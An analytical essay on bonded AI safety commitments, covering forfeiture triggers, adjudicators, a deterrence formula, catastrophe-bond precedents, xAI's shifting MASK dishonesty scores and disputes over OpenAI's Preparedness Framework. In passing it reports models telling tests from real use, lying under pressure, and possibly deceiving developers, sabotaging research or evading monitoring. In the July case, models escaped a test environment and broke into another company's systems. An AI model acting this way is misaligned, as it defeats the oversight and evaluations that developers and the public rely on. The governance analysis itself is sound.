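# Deciding when an AI safety bond is forfeited: triggers and adjudicators

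## What is a bonded AI safety commitment, and why does it depend on who finds a breach?

A bonded AI safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer, backed by money that the developer loses if it breaks the promise. The money, or a bank's promise to pay it, is the safety bond. Losing it is called forfeiture, and the trigger is the event that causes forfeiture under the bond's terms. Other industries have long used similar bonds. Builders post performance bonds that a client can claim if the work isn't finished, and mining companies post bonds to cover the cost of restoring the land. "Bond" here means a deposit at stake, as in bail, rather than a loan that investors trade, although two of the proposals discussed below are loans of that kind.

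Developers have already published many of the promises that a bond could back. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks are built from if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place before going further. The worked example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) concerns models that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The "then" half is hard to fulfil because users can persuade a model to answer requests it should refuse, and anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can undo its refusal training. A promise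 about the model's behaviour therefore also has to cover security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests advanced models, found broadly the same components in each policy: capability thresholds, evaluations of whether a model is approaching them, protection of the weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting if the safeguards fall short.

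### One imagined bond, from posting to payment

Suppose a developer promises that for three years it will not release any model whose ability to help with biological weapons exceeds a set threshold until an outside team has finished testing the model's safeguards. It deposits $1 billion with a bank, the holder, whose only role is to keep the money. The developer owes the promise to a beneficiary, say a public trust set up for the purpose, and only the beneficiary may make a claim. A panel of three specialists is the adjudicator, which decides whether the trigger has occurred.

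If three years pass with no finding of breach, the bank returns the billion with interest. The developer's cost is then any additional return it could have earned by using the money elsewhere.

Suppose that in month 14, with a rival about to launch, the developer releases a model above the threshold when the outside test is half done. Before the bond can be forfeited, somebody has to notice, perhaps an employee or one of the testers. The beneficiary then sends a notice, which may start a cure period, during which the developer can fix the problem and keep its money. If it doesn't, the panel hears both sides, and the developer will argue that the model was below the threshold or that the half of the test that mattered was complete. If the panel finds a breach, the developer can go to court and argue that a billion dollars is disproportionate to what it did. If the developer loses there too,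 the beneficiary may still decide not to collect (a waiver), perhaps because it needs the developer's cooperation next year. The bank pays only if the claim gets through all these steps.

One party can hold more than one of the four roles. Under current frameworks, the developer makes the promise and also rules on whether it kept it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in current AI governance, describes voluntary commitments as a system in which laboratories define what safety means, evaluate themselves against their own standards and interpret the results, with no forum before which they must justify a decision. Adding money to that arrangement would change very little, since the developer itself would have to declare its bond forfeit.

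### When the money deters

Let B be the size of the bond and G what the developer gains by breaking its promise, for instance the profit from reaching the market some months early. A developer that cares only about expected money will comply if

p × B > G

where p is the chance that a breach ends with the developer actually losing the bond. The imagined case gives the parts of p:

p = d × f × e × (1 − w)

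Here d is the chance that someone detects the breach, f the chance that the adjudicator then finds it, e the chance that the law lets the forfeit stand, and w the chance that the beneficiary waives. Each is conditional on the claim having survived the earlier steps, so the multiplication doesn't require the four to be independent.

Moderate values of d, f, e and w can multiply to a small p. In a hypothetical case where d is 0.6, f is 0.7, e is 0.9 and w is 0.5, p is 0.189, so the developer's expected loss from a breach is $189 million of the $1 billion bond. If the breach is worth $300 million, the developer breaches. If the beneficiary never waives, p doubles to 0.378, the expected loss rises to $378 million, and the developer complies, even though the promise and the deposit are the same.

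| Change to the starting case | p | Expected loss on $1 billion | Choice when G is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | $189 million | Breach |
| Courts uphold every forfeiture (e = 1) | 0.210 | $210 million | Breach |
| The adjudicator misses no detected breach (f = 1) | 0.270 | $270 million | Breach |
| Someone detects every breach (d = 1) | 0.315 | $315 million | Comply |
| The beneficiary never waives (w = 0) | 0.378 | $378 million | Comply |

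A perfect adjudicator and courts that always enforced the forfeiture would together bring the expected loss to exactly $300 million, which leaves the developer indifferent between keeping the commitment and breaching it. The steps most likely to fail have the most room for improvement. In this example those are detection and waiver, which contract drafters may well think about last.

Detecting a breach is also hard for a reason particular to AI. The "if" half of an if-then commitment depends on what a model can do, and the developer itself may not know. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That uncertainty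 is a sensible reason for caution, but a much weaker basis for telling a panel that the threshold was crossed and a billion dollars is due.

To outweigh a gain of $300 million, the bond would have to exceed about $1.59 billion at p = 0.189, or about $794 million at p = 0.378. Raising the bond may not increase the expected loss, however, because p probably falls as B grows. A court has more reason to strike down a larger sum, and a panel may hesitate to ruin a company over a disputed test. If doubling the bond from $1 billion to $2 billion cut e from 0.9 to 0.4, the expected loss would fall from $189 million to $168 million.

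*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains a version of the condition with p fixed at 1, applied to states rather than companies. In its simplest model, a state promises not to use an overwhelming lead in AI to crush its adversaries, and incurs a penalty m if it does. An aggressive state holds back only if m is at least as large as what it would gain. If the penalty is not certain, the sum required is G divided by p, which is more than five times the gain when p is 0.189. Patell and Guest also note that if powerful AI brings enormous wealth, an amount that looks very large when it is set aside may look trivial by the time the temptation arrives. A three-year bond sized for a $300 million gain does little in its third year if the gain has grown to $2 billion by then.

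So far only guilty developers lose money. Let q be the chance of false forfeiture, meaning that a developer that kept its promise loses the bond anyway, after any court challenge or waiver. Complying now has an expected cost of q × B. Breaching brings G and costs p × B. The developer complies if

(p − q) × B > G

How strongly the bond deters a breach depends on the difference between p, the chance of forfeiture after a breach, and q, the chance of forfeiture without one. In the favourable case with no waiver, p is 0.378. If q is 0.05, the difference is worth $328 million and the developer still complies. Raising q to 0.10 reduces that to $278 million, and the developer breaches, even though the treatment of real breaches hasn't changed. A developer that could lose the bond even if it complies has less reason to give up the gain from a breach.

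This matters for the choice of adjudicator, because a stricter panel can deter less. Suppose a cautious panel finds 70 per cent of the breaches that reach it and has a q of 0.02. A stern one finds 90 per cent but raises q to 0.15 by resolving doubts against the developer. With d and e as before and no waiver, the gap is 0.358 under the cautious panel and 0.336 under the stern one, so the stern panel deters less even though it catches more breaches. Honest developers would also be very reluctant to accept the bond under the stern panel, because even a developer that fully intends to keep its promise would face an expected loss of $150 million from making it.

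### Broken promises and actual harm

All of this assumes a conduct trigger, where the developer forfeits the bond for breaking a commitment. Most existing proposals use a harm trigger, where a payment is due because harm occurred. The two triggers can give different results, because a developer can skip a promised test without any harm following, or keep every promise and still see its model involved in a disaster.

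Harm triggers have several advantages. A large loss is hard to hide, which makes it easier to detect. Nobody has to specify the right precautions in advance, so the developer, which knows its systems best, can find the cheapest way to be safe. The forfeited money can also go to victims. Finally, a harm trigger applies whichever danger causes the loss, while an if-then commitment written in 2024 may address the wrong danger by 2027.

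A harm trigger, though, is a weak deterrent against rare disasters, even if everyone sees the harm and traces it to the right company, courts uphold the forfeit, and no one waives it. Suppose that breaking the promise raises the chance of disaster during the bond's term from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Then p is 0.05 and q is 0.01 in the condition above, and a $1 billion bond deters only breaches that would gain the developer less than $40 million. Deterring a breach that would gain it $300 million would take a bond of more than $7.5 billion. A conduct trigger can be a stronger deterrent because it depends on the breach, which is certain once the developer commits it, rather than on harm that will probably never come. But someone must be in a position to see the breach and prove it. A conduct trigger also works before the damage is done, which matters a good deal if no fund could repair it.

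### What the nearest proposals say about triggers and deciders

Two recent designs borrow from the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a secure account for a few years. If a disaster of a specified severity strikes, the money pays claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back with generous interest.

Under a 2026 proposal for an AI risk bond, a developer issues a bond against rogue behaviour by its own system. The bond covers a documented departure from stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or misleading results, so the trigger requires both conduct and harm. Each issuer writes its own trigger before sale. The rationale is that even developers cannot foresee everything their systems may do, so a regulator's fixed list would soon be out of date, and that investors will demand a higher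 yield if the definition is weak. Before the sale, accredited auditors, subject to independence rules, rate the developer's risk management and its proposed trigger. The design assigns nobody to decide afterwards whether a payout event has happened.

The claim about yields is the crux, and the proposal's own model seems to cut against it. In the model, investors lose everything if the system's impact, Z, turns out at or below a negative threshold τ. Write F(τ) for the chance of that, r for the return on a safe asset, R for the return on the bond when it does not pay out, and u for the investors' utility, with u(0) = 0. In equilibrium

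(1 − F(τ)) × u(R) = u(r)

Making a system safer lowers F(τ), and so does disclosure that makes outcomes more predictable, as long as investors expect the system to do better than the threshold. Developers have an incentive to do both, because a lower F(τ) lets them borrow more cheaply. But lowering τ, so that only a worse disaster counts, also reduces F(τ), and investors should like a trigger that almost never fires. Vague terms might cost the issuer money, since no one can price them, but narrow terms should save it money. Auditors could give a narrow trigger a poor rating, but investors who read the terms would see a good return for little risk, and their buying would push the yield back down.

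Once the bond has sold at a fixed yield, a payout also costs the investors their principal, while the developer pays only later, through a worse price on its next issue. If that came to an extra three percentage points on $1 billion for three years, the developer would stand to lose $90 million, and its expected loss would be smaller because a payout is not certain. The AI risk bond therefore looks to me more like insurance than a hostage. It can compensate victims quickly, which is its stated purpose, but it puts little of the developer's money behind the developer's promise.

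*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes similar AI catastrophe bonds and discusses triggers in more detail. All of its triggers are harm triggers. A payout could follow a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow. It could follow a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to resources above some limit. This is fast, but someone still has to choose events that reliably indicate catastrophe. Or it could follow total AI losses across the industry, which avoids disputes over whose system was to blame but, for the same reason, weakens each company's incentive to be careful. As a compromise, the article suggests moving funds into escrow when the measurable event occurs and paying them out after a court, acting as the adjudicator, confirms liability.

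Investors again bear the loss. The developer's incentive comes from its annual payment, part of which would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. In the article's example, five laboratories each pay about $10 million a year, enough to support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Even if a bad safety score doubled a laboratory's payment, the extra $10 million a year would be small compared with a $300 million gain. The incentive would be stronger if regulators required cover for a licence, as the article also suggests, because a developer that investors refused to back could then not operate.

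Patell and Guest sketch an escrow that is closer to a true safety bond, because the party making the promise, the United States government, puts up its own assets and loses them if it breaks the promise. They call the idea speculative and see three difficulties. First, a government could wait until the assets are returned and then break its promise. To prevent this, they suggest housing AI chips abroad indefinitely while the owner keeps using them remotely, or setting the return date well after AI reaches some agreed level. Second, the amount must be small enough to be politically possible but large enough to matter to a country that AI has made far richer. Third, a state that powerful might take the assets back by force, though the holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed the breach.

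For a company, the return date and the amount carry over almost unchanged, with lawyers replacing the armed raid. More importantly, the holder detects the breach, judges it and destroys the pledge. This removes several steps at which a claim can fail, but also anyone who might correct a mistake. Patell and Guest face the same trade-off in a related scheme for automatic penalties. Their precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which a complaint of serious non-performance restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They note that a power to halt the penalty lets guilty parties escape it, while having no such power risks disastrous false positives. In the terms used above, the choice is between a higher w and a higher q.

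*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) describes bonds of computing time that AI agents, rather than their developers, would forfeit for violating a contract. It leaves the enforcement mechanism to future work. Its formal results hold for any mechanism that applies the rules faithfully, so they assume the faithful enforcement that a safety bond has to secure.

A short search of news coverage, research papers and the wider web found no frontier developer that had posted a bond on its own conduct. The most prominent recent commitment, an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026, has no money behind it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, to have an independent external auditor assess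 them, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). If an auditor found a breach and reported it to the company's board, no one outside the company would have a bond to collect.

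## Should forfeiture follow a measurable fact or a judgment?

A tester who watched a developer cut a promised safety test short may know, as the developer does, that the developer broke its word. To have the bond forfeited, the beneficiary still has to convince outsiders. Contract theorists call a fact observable if the parties themselves know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore studied a buyer and a seller who both learn what a good is worth and what it costs to make, while a court sees little more than whether they traded. The buyer and seller can't write a contract that ties the price to value or cost, because whoever would lose from the truth can deny it and the court can't tell who is right.

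A bond has the same problem. If a panel cannot distinguish breach from compliance, it will order forfeiture equally often in both cases. In the terms used above, p then equals q, and the bond does not deter breach, however large it is.

To get around this, the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo designed procedures (*Subgame Perfect Implementation*, 1988) in which one party reports a fact, the other may challenge the report, and fines make false reports unprofitable. But these procedures work only if both parties know the fact, and the beneficiary of a safety bond often doesn't, because the developer ran the test and has the logs.

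Whether a trigger can be verified also depends partly on how much is spent on checking it. A panel with a year, full access and a budget of $20 million could settle questions that a panel with a month and a folder of documents could not. The drafter of the bond can therefore choose a trigger that anyone can check cheaply, such as a test score, or one that needs an expensive judgment, such as whether a risk was acceptable.

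### Paying for detail now or argument later

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the content of an obligation is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles it before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves the adjudicator to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for adjudicators and for everyone who has to predict their decisions. If the same situation comes up often, a rule is the better choice because it is written once and used many times. If situations are rare and unlike each other, most of the drafting is wasted.

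Frontier AI falls between the two. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and the next one may be different enough to make last year's test useless. But whether the developer ran its tests before release is much the same question for every model and every developer. That is a reason to write rules about testing procedure now, even if nobody can yet write a good rule for when a model is too dangerous.

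Robert Scott and George Triantis, in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), add that the parties may never need the adjudicator. They pay for careful drafting in every contract but for litigation only in the few that end in a dispute, so it can make sense to promise "best efforts" and let a court decide what that required. Suppose a precise clause costs $3 million to draft and $1 million to litigate, while a vague one costs $500,000 to draft and $15 million to litigate. The vague clause is cheaper if the chance of a dispute is below about 18 per cent. By the time of a dispute, the court also knows which of the many things that might have gone wrong actually did.

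For a $1 billion bond, legal fees matter much less than how a developer tempted to risk forfeiture expects a panel to rule. A vague clause makes the ruling hard to predict, and a company eager to launch will probably assume that the panel would rule in its favour.

Albert Choi and George Triantis's *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) makes a more interesting case for vagueness. It examines the "material adverse change" clause in company takeovers, which lets a buyer walk away if the target's business deteriorates badly before the deal closes. The parties could specify a number, such as a 20 per cent fall in earnings, but usually don't. Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of litigating a vague term can benefit both sides. A buyer that must spend heavily to prove its case will litigate only when it has seen good evidence of a real deterioration, so its decision to litigate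 reveals information that the court lacks. The seller then faces fewer opportunistic claims and has more reason to look after the business.

This works if the claimant is well informed and has its own money at stake. A takeover buyer usually meets both conditions. A public trust that holds an AI developer's promise may meet neither, and the cost that discourages a buyer from making weak claims could keep the trust from making most of its good ones.

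### What happened when bonds relied on measurements

Catastrophe bonds show how measured triggers work in practice. Many use a parametric trigger, which is based on a physical or statistical reading, such as air pressure, instead of an assessment of losses. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of swaps, which passed on the same risk, to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. For a coronavirus, the lower trigger required 12 weeks since the outbreak began, at least 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country, and cases still growing by a set statistical test.

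The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The bonds' calculation agent confirmed a payout only in mid-April, and about $196 million then went to 64 countries. An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because fewer than 20 of them died in a second country.

Jamaica's $150 million bond, which the World Bank issued in 2024, used a measured trigger, the central air pressure of a storm as it crossed boxes drawn on a map around the island. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so the payout rose as the pressure fell. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage when it passed just off the south coast as a Category 4 storm in July 2024, but its pressure in the relevant boxes stayed above the threshold and the bond paid nothing. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa's pressure fell to about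 892 millibars, and Jamaica quickly received the full $150 million.

Insurers call the gap between the measure and the loss "basis risk". Beryl doesn't prove that the bond was badly designed, because Jamaica had bought cover for the very worst storms, at a price that reflected this. Jamaica also held other policies for lesser storms, some of which paid after Beryl.

For a safety bond, the gap is between the measure and the breach. Breaches that the measure misses lower p, and readings that wrongly trigger forfeiture for a compliant developer raise q. The problem is worse than it is for hurricanes because developers respond to the terms of a bond. If a trigger covers nine of the ten ways to break a promise, a developer set on breaking it will look for the tenth, where p is zero.

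### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which develops the Grok models, once adopted a numerical limit of the kind a bond might use, though without any money behind it. xAI (2025), in a *Risk Management Framework* dated 20 August, made it a criterion for deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and xAI used 1,000 of them. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, asks separately and neutrally what it believes, and compares the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model's stated beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them.

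Six days later xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a rate of 71.9 per cent for a coding model. xAI said the result raised no "serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It did not mention the 50 per cent limit. Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running tests such as MASK.

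In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher interprets xAI as saying that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. She objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that takes actions than in one that only talks. Her article draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a group that monitors such policies.

If a bond had depended on this limit, both sides would have had a case. The beneficiary could point out that the criterion covered "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. xAI could cite a passage in the same framework allowing that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. The parties would have agreed on the 71.9 per cent figure and argued only about whether the limit applied to the model, so the figure's precision would not have helped the panel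 decide.

Later results raised a different difficulty, which is that one model can have several scores.

| Model | Published | Test setting | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | With reasoning / without | 47% / 63% |
| Grok 4 Fast, plus honesty instruction | September 2025 | With reasoning / without | 21% / 54% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | With reasoning / without | 49% / 46% |
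| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | Regraded MASK | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | Regraded MASK | 1.90% |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains four rates for the same model, two on each side of the limit. The lower pair came from adding three sentences about truthfulness to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's message. In one passage xAI wrote that it had implemented an instruction to be honest, and in another that the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. A panel would need to know which was true before it could say which score counted.

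Grok 4.1's rate was 49 per cent, just under the limit of 50. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of possible questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 49 per cent is not distinguishable from 50. (Gallagher calls the 49 per cent an honesty rate, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports it as a dishonesty rate.) xAI credited honesty training with lowering the rate, although the earlier Grok 4 had a lower rate, 43 per cent.

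xAI (2025) kept both the limit and the exception for beneficial releases in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December, which it wrote to comply with California law. Then the measure itself began to change. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the company used a modified version of MASK without describing the modification, and it reported no score for the multi-agent version of the model, because the test's prompts interfered with the agents' instructions. xAI (2026) dropped the limit from its June framework and put no other numerical risk threshold in its place. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* introduced a grading method that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, and described the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The same method produced the figure in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

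Excluding role-play may well improve the test, since playing a liar isn't lying. But the model and the grading changed together, so nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the fall from 27 per cent to below 1 per cent reflects greater honesty. Under a bond, the party with money at stake should not be able to choose the grader after signing.

The developer also shouldn't know the test questions. xAI's documents show that it trained its models to be honest, which is desirable, but they don't show that it trained them on MASK. With a billion dollars at stake, though, a developer would have a strong incentive to train its models on questions like those in the test. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued more generally that strong rewards for what is measured draw effort away from what isn't. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*,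 makes the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, even a perfectly administered MASK limit would have had enormous basis risk.

### Which safety promises can an outsider check?

Typical promises differ a great deal in what a beneficiary would have to prove.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | What the parties could still dispute |
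|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a date | The public record on that date | Whether an incomplete draft counts |
| Run a named test before release | Test report, logs and release date | Version, settings and effort |
| Keep model weights at a security level | An audit against a named standard | Whether the controls worked between audits |
| Deploy only if the risk is acceptable | Expert evidence about the danger | Almost everything |

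Even a deadline needs a definition of what is due. xAI had promised a framework in time for a February 2025 summit. According to Gallagher, it published a draft that month consisting largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late. A bond's beneficiary would say that xAI missed the deadline, but xAI could say that it had published a framework.

Security promises are easier to check if they refer to an outside standard. In August 2025 xAI described its security as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. Short of an actual theft, it is hard to see what would prove that false. By June 2026 xAI was citing a US government standard, NIST 800-171, and a recognised form of security audit, SOC 2 Type II. An outsider can find out whether an auditor issued a report. That makes the promise easier to enforce, but it is now a slightly different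 promise, because an audit report doesn't establish that a capable thief would fail.

Promises about acceptable risk are the hardest to prove and the closest to what a bond is for. In the policies that METR compares, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above its "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young. Most developers rely on such wording, and a 2026 dispute over one of OpenAI's releases was about how to interpret it. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "measurable" risk tiers.

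A contract can sometimes turn a judgment into a fact by specifying in advance how to make it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe agreements for AI agents in which software blocks any action that the agent cannot prove to be within the terms. Compliance with some terms is hard to prove, such as a requirement that a hotel be good enough for a family. For these, the parties choose a procedure at signing, for instance a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. In their example, the agent may book only hotels that score at least 7 out of 10, and each hotel's score is recorded so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. A safety bond could fix the grader of a test in the same way, which would have prevented the changes of method at xAI. Fixing the grader would not make the test a good one, because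 enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing", as Ciliberto and colleagues concede.

### Redrafting a vague promise

In its June 2026 framework, xAI commits to proceeding with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", and says the final decision will reflect "an overall judgment". This is nearly useless as a trigger because xAI can meet the condition by deciding that the risks are acceptable. Its 2025 frameworks are more useful because their second criterion for deployment was a number. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A bond could use that threshold as follows.

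> The Developer forfeits $200 million if, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, it or any company it controls gives anyone except the Laboratory access to a Covered Model before the Laboratory has signed a passing report on that model. A Covered Model is any language model whose weights the Developer had not released by 31 December 2026, whatever its intended use. A model passes if it answers no more than 80 of the 2,000 restricted questions in the Sealed Set, as graded by the method in Annex A, in every mode the Developer will offer and with the system prompt and filters that users will encounter. The evidence is the signed report and the dated record of first access.

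The trigger applies to the developer and its subsidiaries when they give access to a model, which happens on a specific date. The phrase "whatever its intended use" would have covered Grok Code Fast 1, and "every mode" would have covered Grok 4 Fast with reasoning turned off. The laboratory keeps the questions sealed so that nobody can train a model on them.

A rate of one in 20 would be 100 of the 2,000 questions, but the clause sets the pass mark at 80 to allow for luck. If the questions are independent, a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would pass in a given mode only about 2 per cent of the time, while one at 3 per cent would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. A model at 4 per cent, which is safe by xAI's old criterion, would fail nearly half the time. That would be intolerable if failing the test cost $200 million, but here failing only delays the release. The developer forfeits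 the bond for releasing the model without a passing report, and it knows before the release whether it has one. Tying forfeiture to an act the developer controls, rather than to the score, keeps false forfeiture rare even though the test is noisy.

The redraft also has many drawbacks. It covers biology and chemistry but not cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control, and it excludes models that the developer uses only internally. A model could decline all 2,000 questions and still help a user who spreads a dangerous request over fifty harmless ones. The developer could loosen its filters the day after release, and preventing that would require a continuing duty and someone to monitor it. Every small update to the weights needs a new test, which is expensive and could delay a security fix. The developer also can't give an unfinished model to outside safety researchers, which xAI's old framework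 allowed and most people would want. An exception for "trusted" users would solve that but reopen the argument about scope.

Scott and Triantis point out that parties can combine precise terms with vague ones, and a bond could do this by making a smaller sum depend on a judgment. The developer might forfeit a further $50 million if a panel found that it had released a model knowing of a serious danger that the sealed questions did not cover. Proving what the developer knew would be slow and uncertain, so this part of the bond would deter much less per dollar than the rest. But without it, a developer whose own researchers had found such a danger could release the model with a passing report and forfeit nothing.

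## What happened when developers were accused of breaking their own safety frameworks?

Twice in 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. In February, they said it had released a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. In July, they said it should have halted development of models that had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had no money at stake either time, but a bond's terms could have been copied word for word from the disputed sentences in the framework, so the two cases are a good test of how a panel would have ruled.

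OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards during development as well as deployment.

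Suppose OpenAI had deposited $1 billion, as in the earlier example, and the only term was that it would forfeit the money if it violated this document.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. It chose the label as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a result the company considers necessary but not sufficient for High.

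For "large-scale internal deployment" of High cybersecurity models, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards are meant to protect OpenAI from the model, for instance if it deceives its developers or sabotages their research while staff are using it.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High label for cyber capability, then apparently released it without the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI said it had complied with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry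 out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, where OpenAI warns that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy could get around its monitoring and so hide every other danger. The next column lists the safeguards, and it does not make the safeguard against misalignment conditional on long-range autonomy.

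OpenAI's best argument is that the two columns should be read together. The second is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard addresses a risk in the first column. If a model can't act on its own for long, this particular risk doesn't arise. The word "guidelines" also helps OpenAI's case.

The beneficiary's best argument comes from the appendix that the requirement cites. The appendix lists claims that OpenAI could establish to show that it had dealt with the misalignment risk, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". That entry would be pointless if the requirement applied only to autonomous models, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives effect to every part of a document. On this reading, a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it.

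Another passage could help either side. In a table of capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories". The beneficiary could point out that the condition mentions only High or Critical capability, and OpenAI could reply that it appears in the row for autonomy, under the heading "Potential response". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's post about the 2025 version that predates the dispute, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards. It also criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

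Whichever reading the panel chose, it would still have to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

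The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber scenarios. A model can also improve a good deal without meeting the framework's definition, which requires enough autonomy to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction.

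Because the evidence was so mixed, the burden of proof could settle the case. Whichever side had to prove its claim would probably lose, because OpenAI had only proxy tests to show that the model lacked autonomy, and the beneficiary had no good test to show that it was autonomous. OpenAI also couldn't easily rely on its other precautions. It was monitoring all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

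OpenAI might instead have argued that it never established that the model was High. That would be awkward, because it had described the High label as "activating the associated safeguards". The dispute would then be over which safeguards are "associated" with High. The beneficiary would include all those in the High row of the table, while OpenAI would leave out the one against misalignment unless the model was also autonomous. The beneficiary has the better reading of the text, mainly because of the appendix, but a panel could reasonably side with OpenAI. It might be especially reluctant to take a billion dollars from a company over safeguards missing from a model it had labelled High only as a precaution.

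### A promise to halt

The second dispute concerned the Critical threshold. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

In the framework, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches Critical, it will "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets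 when given only a general goal.

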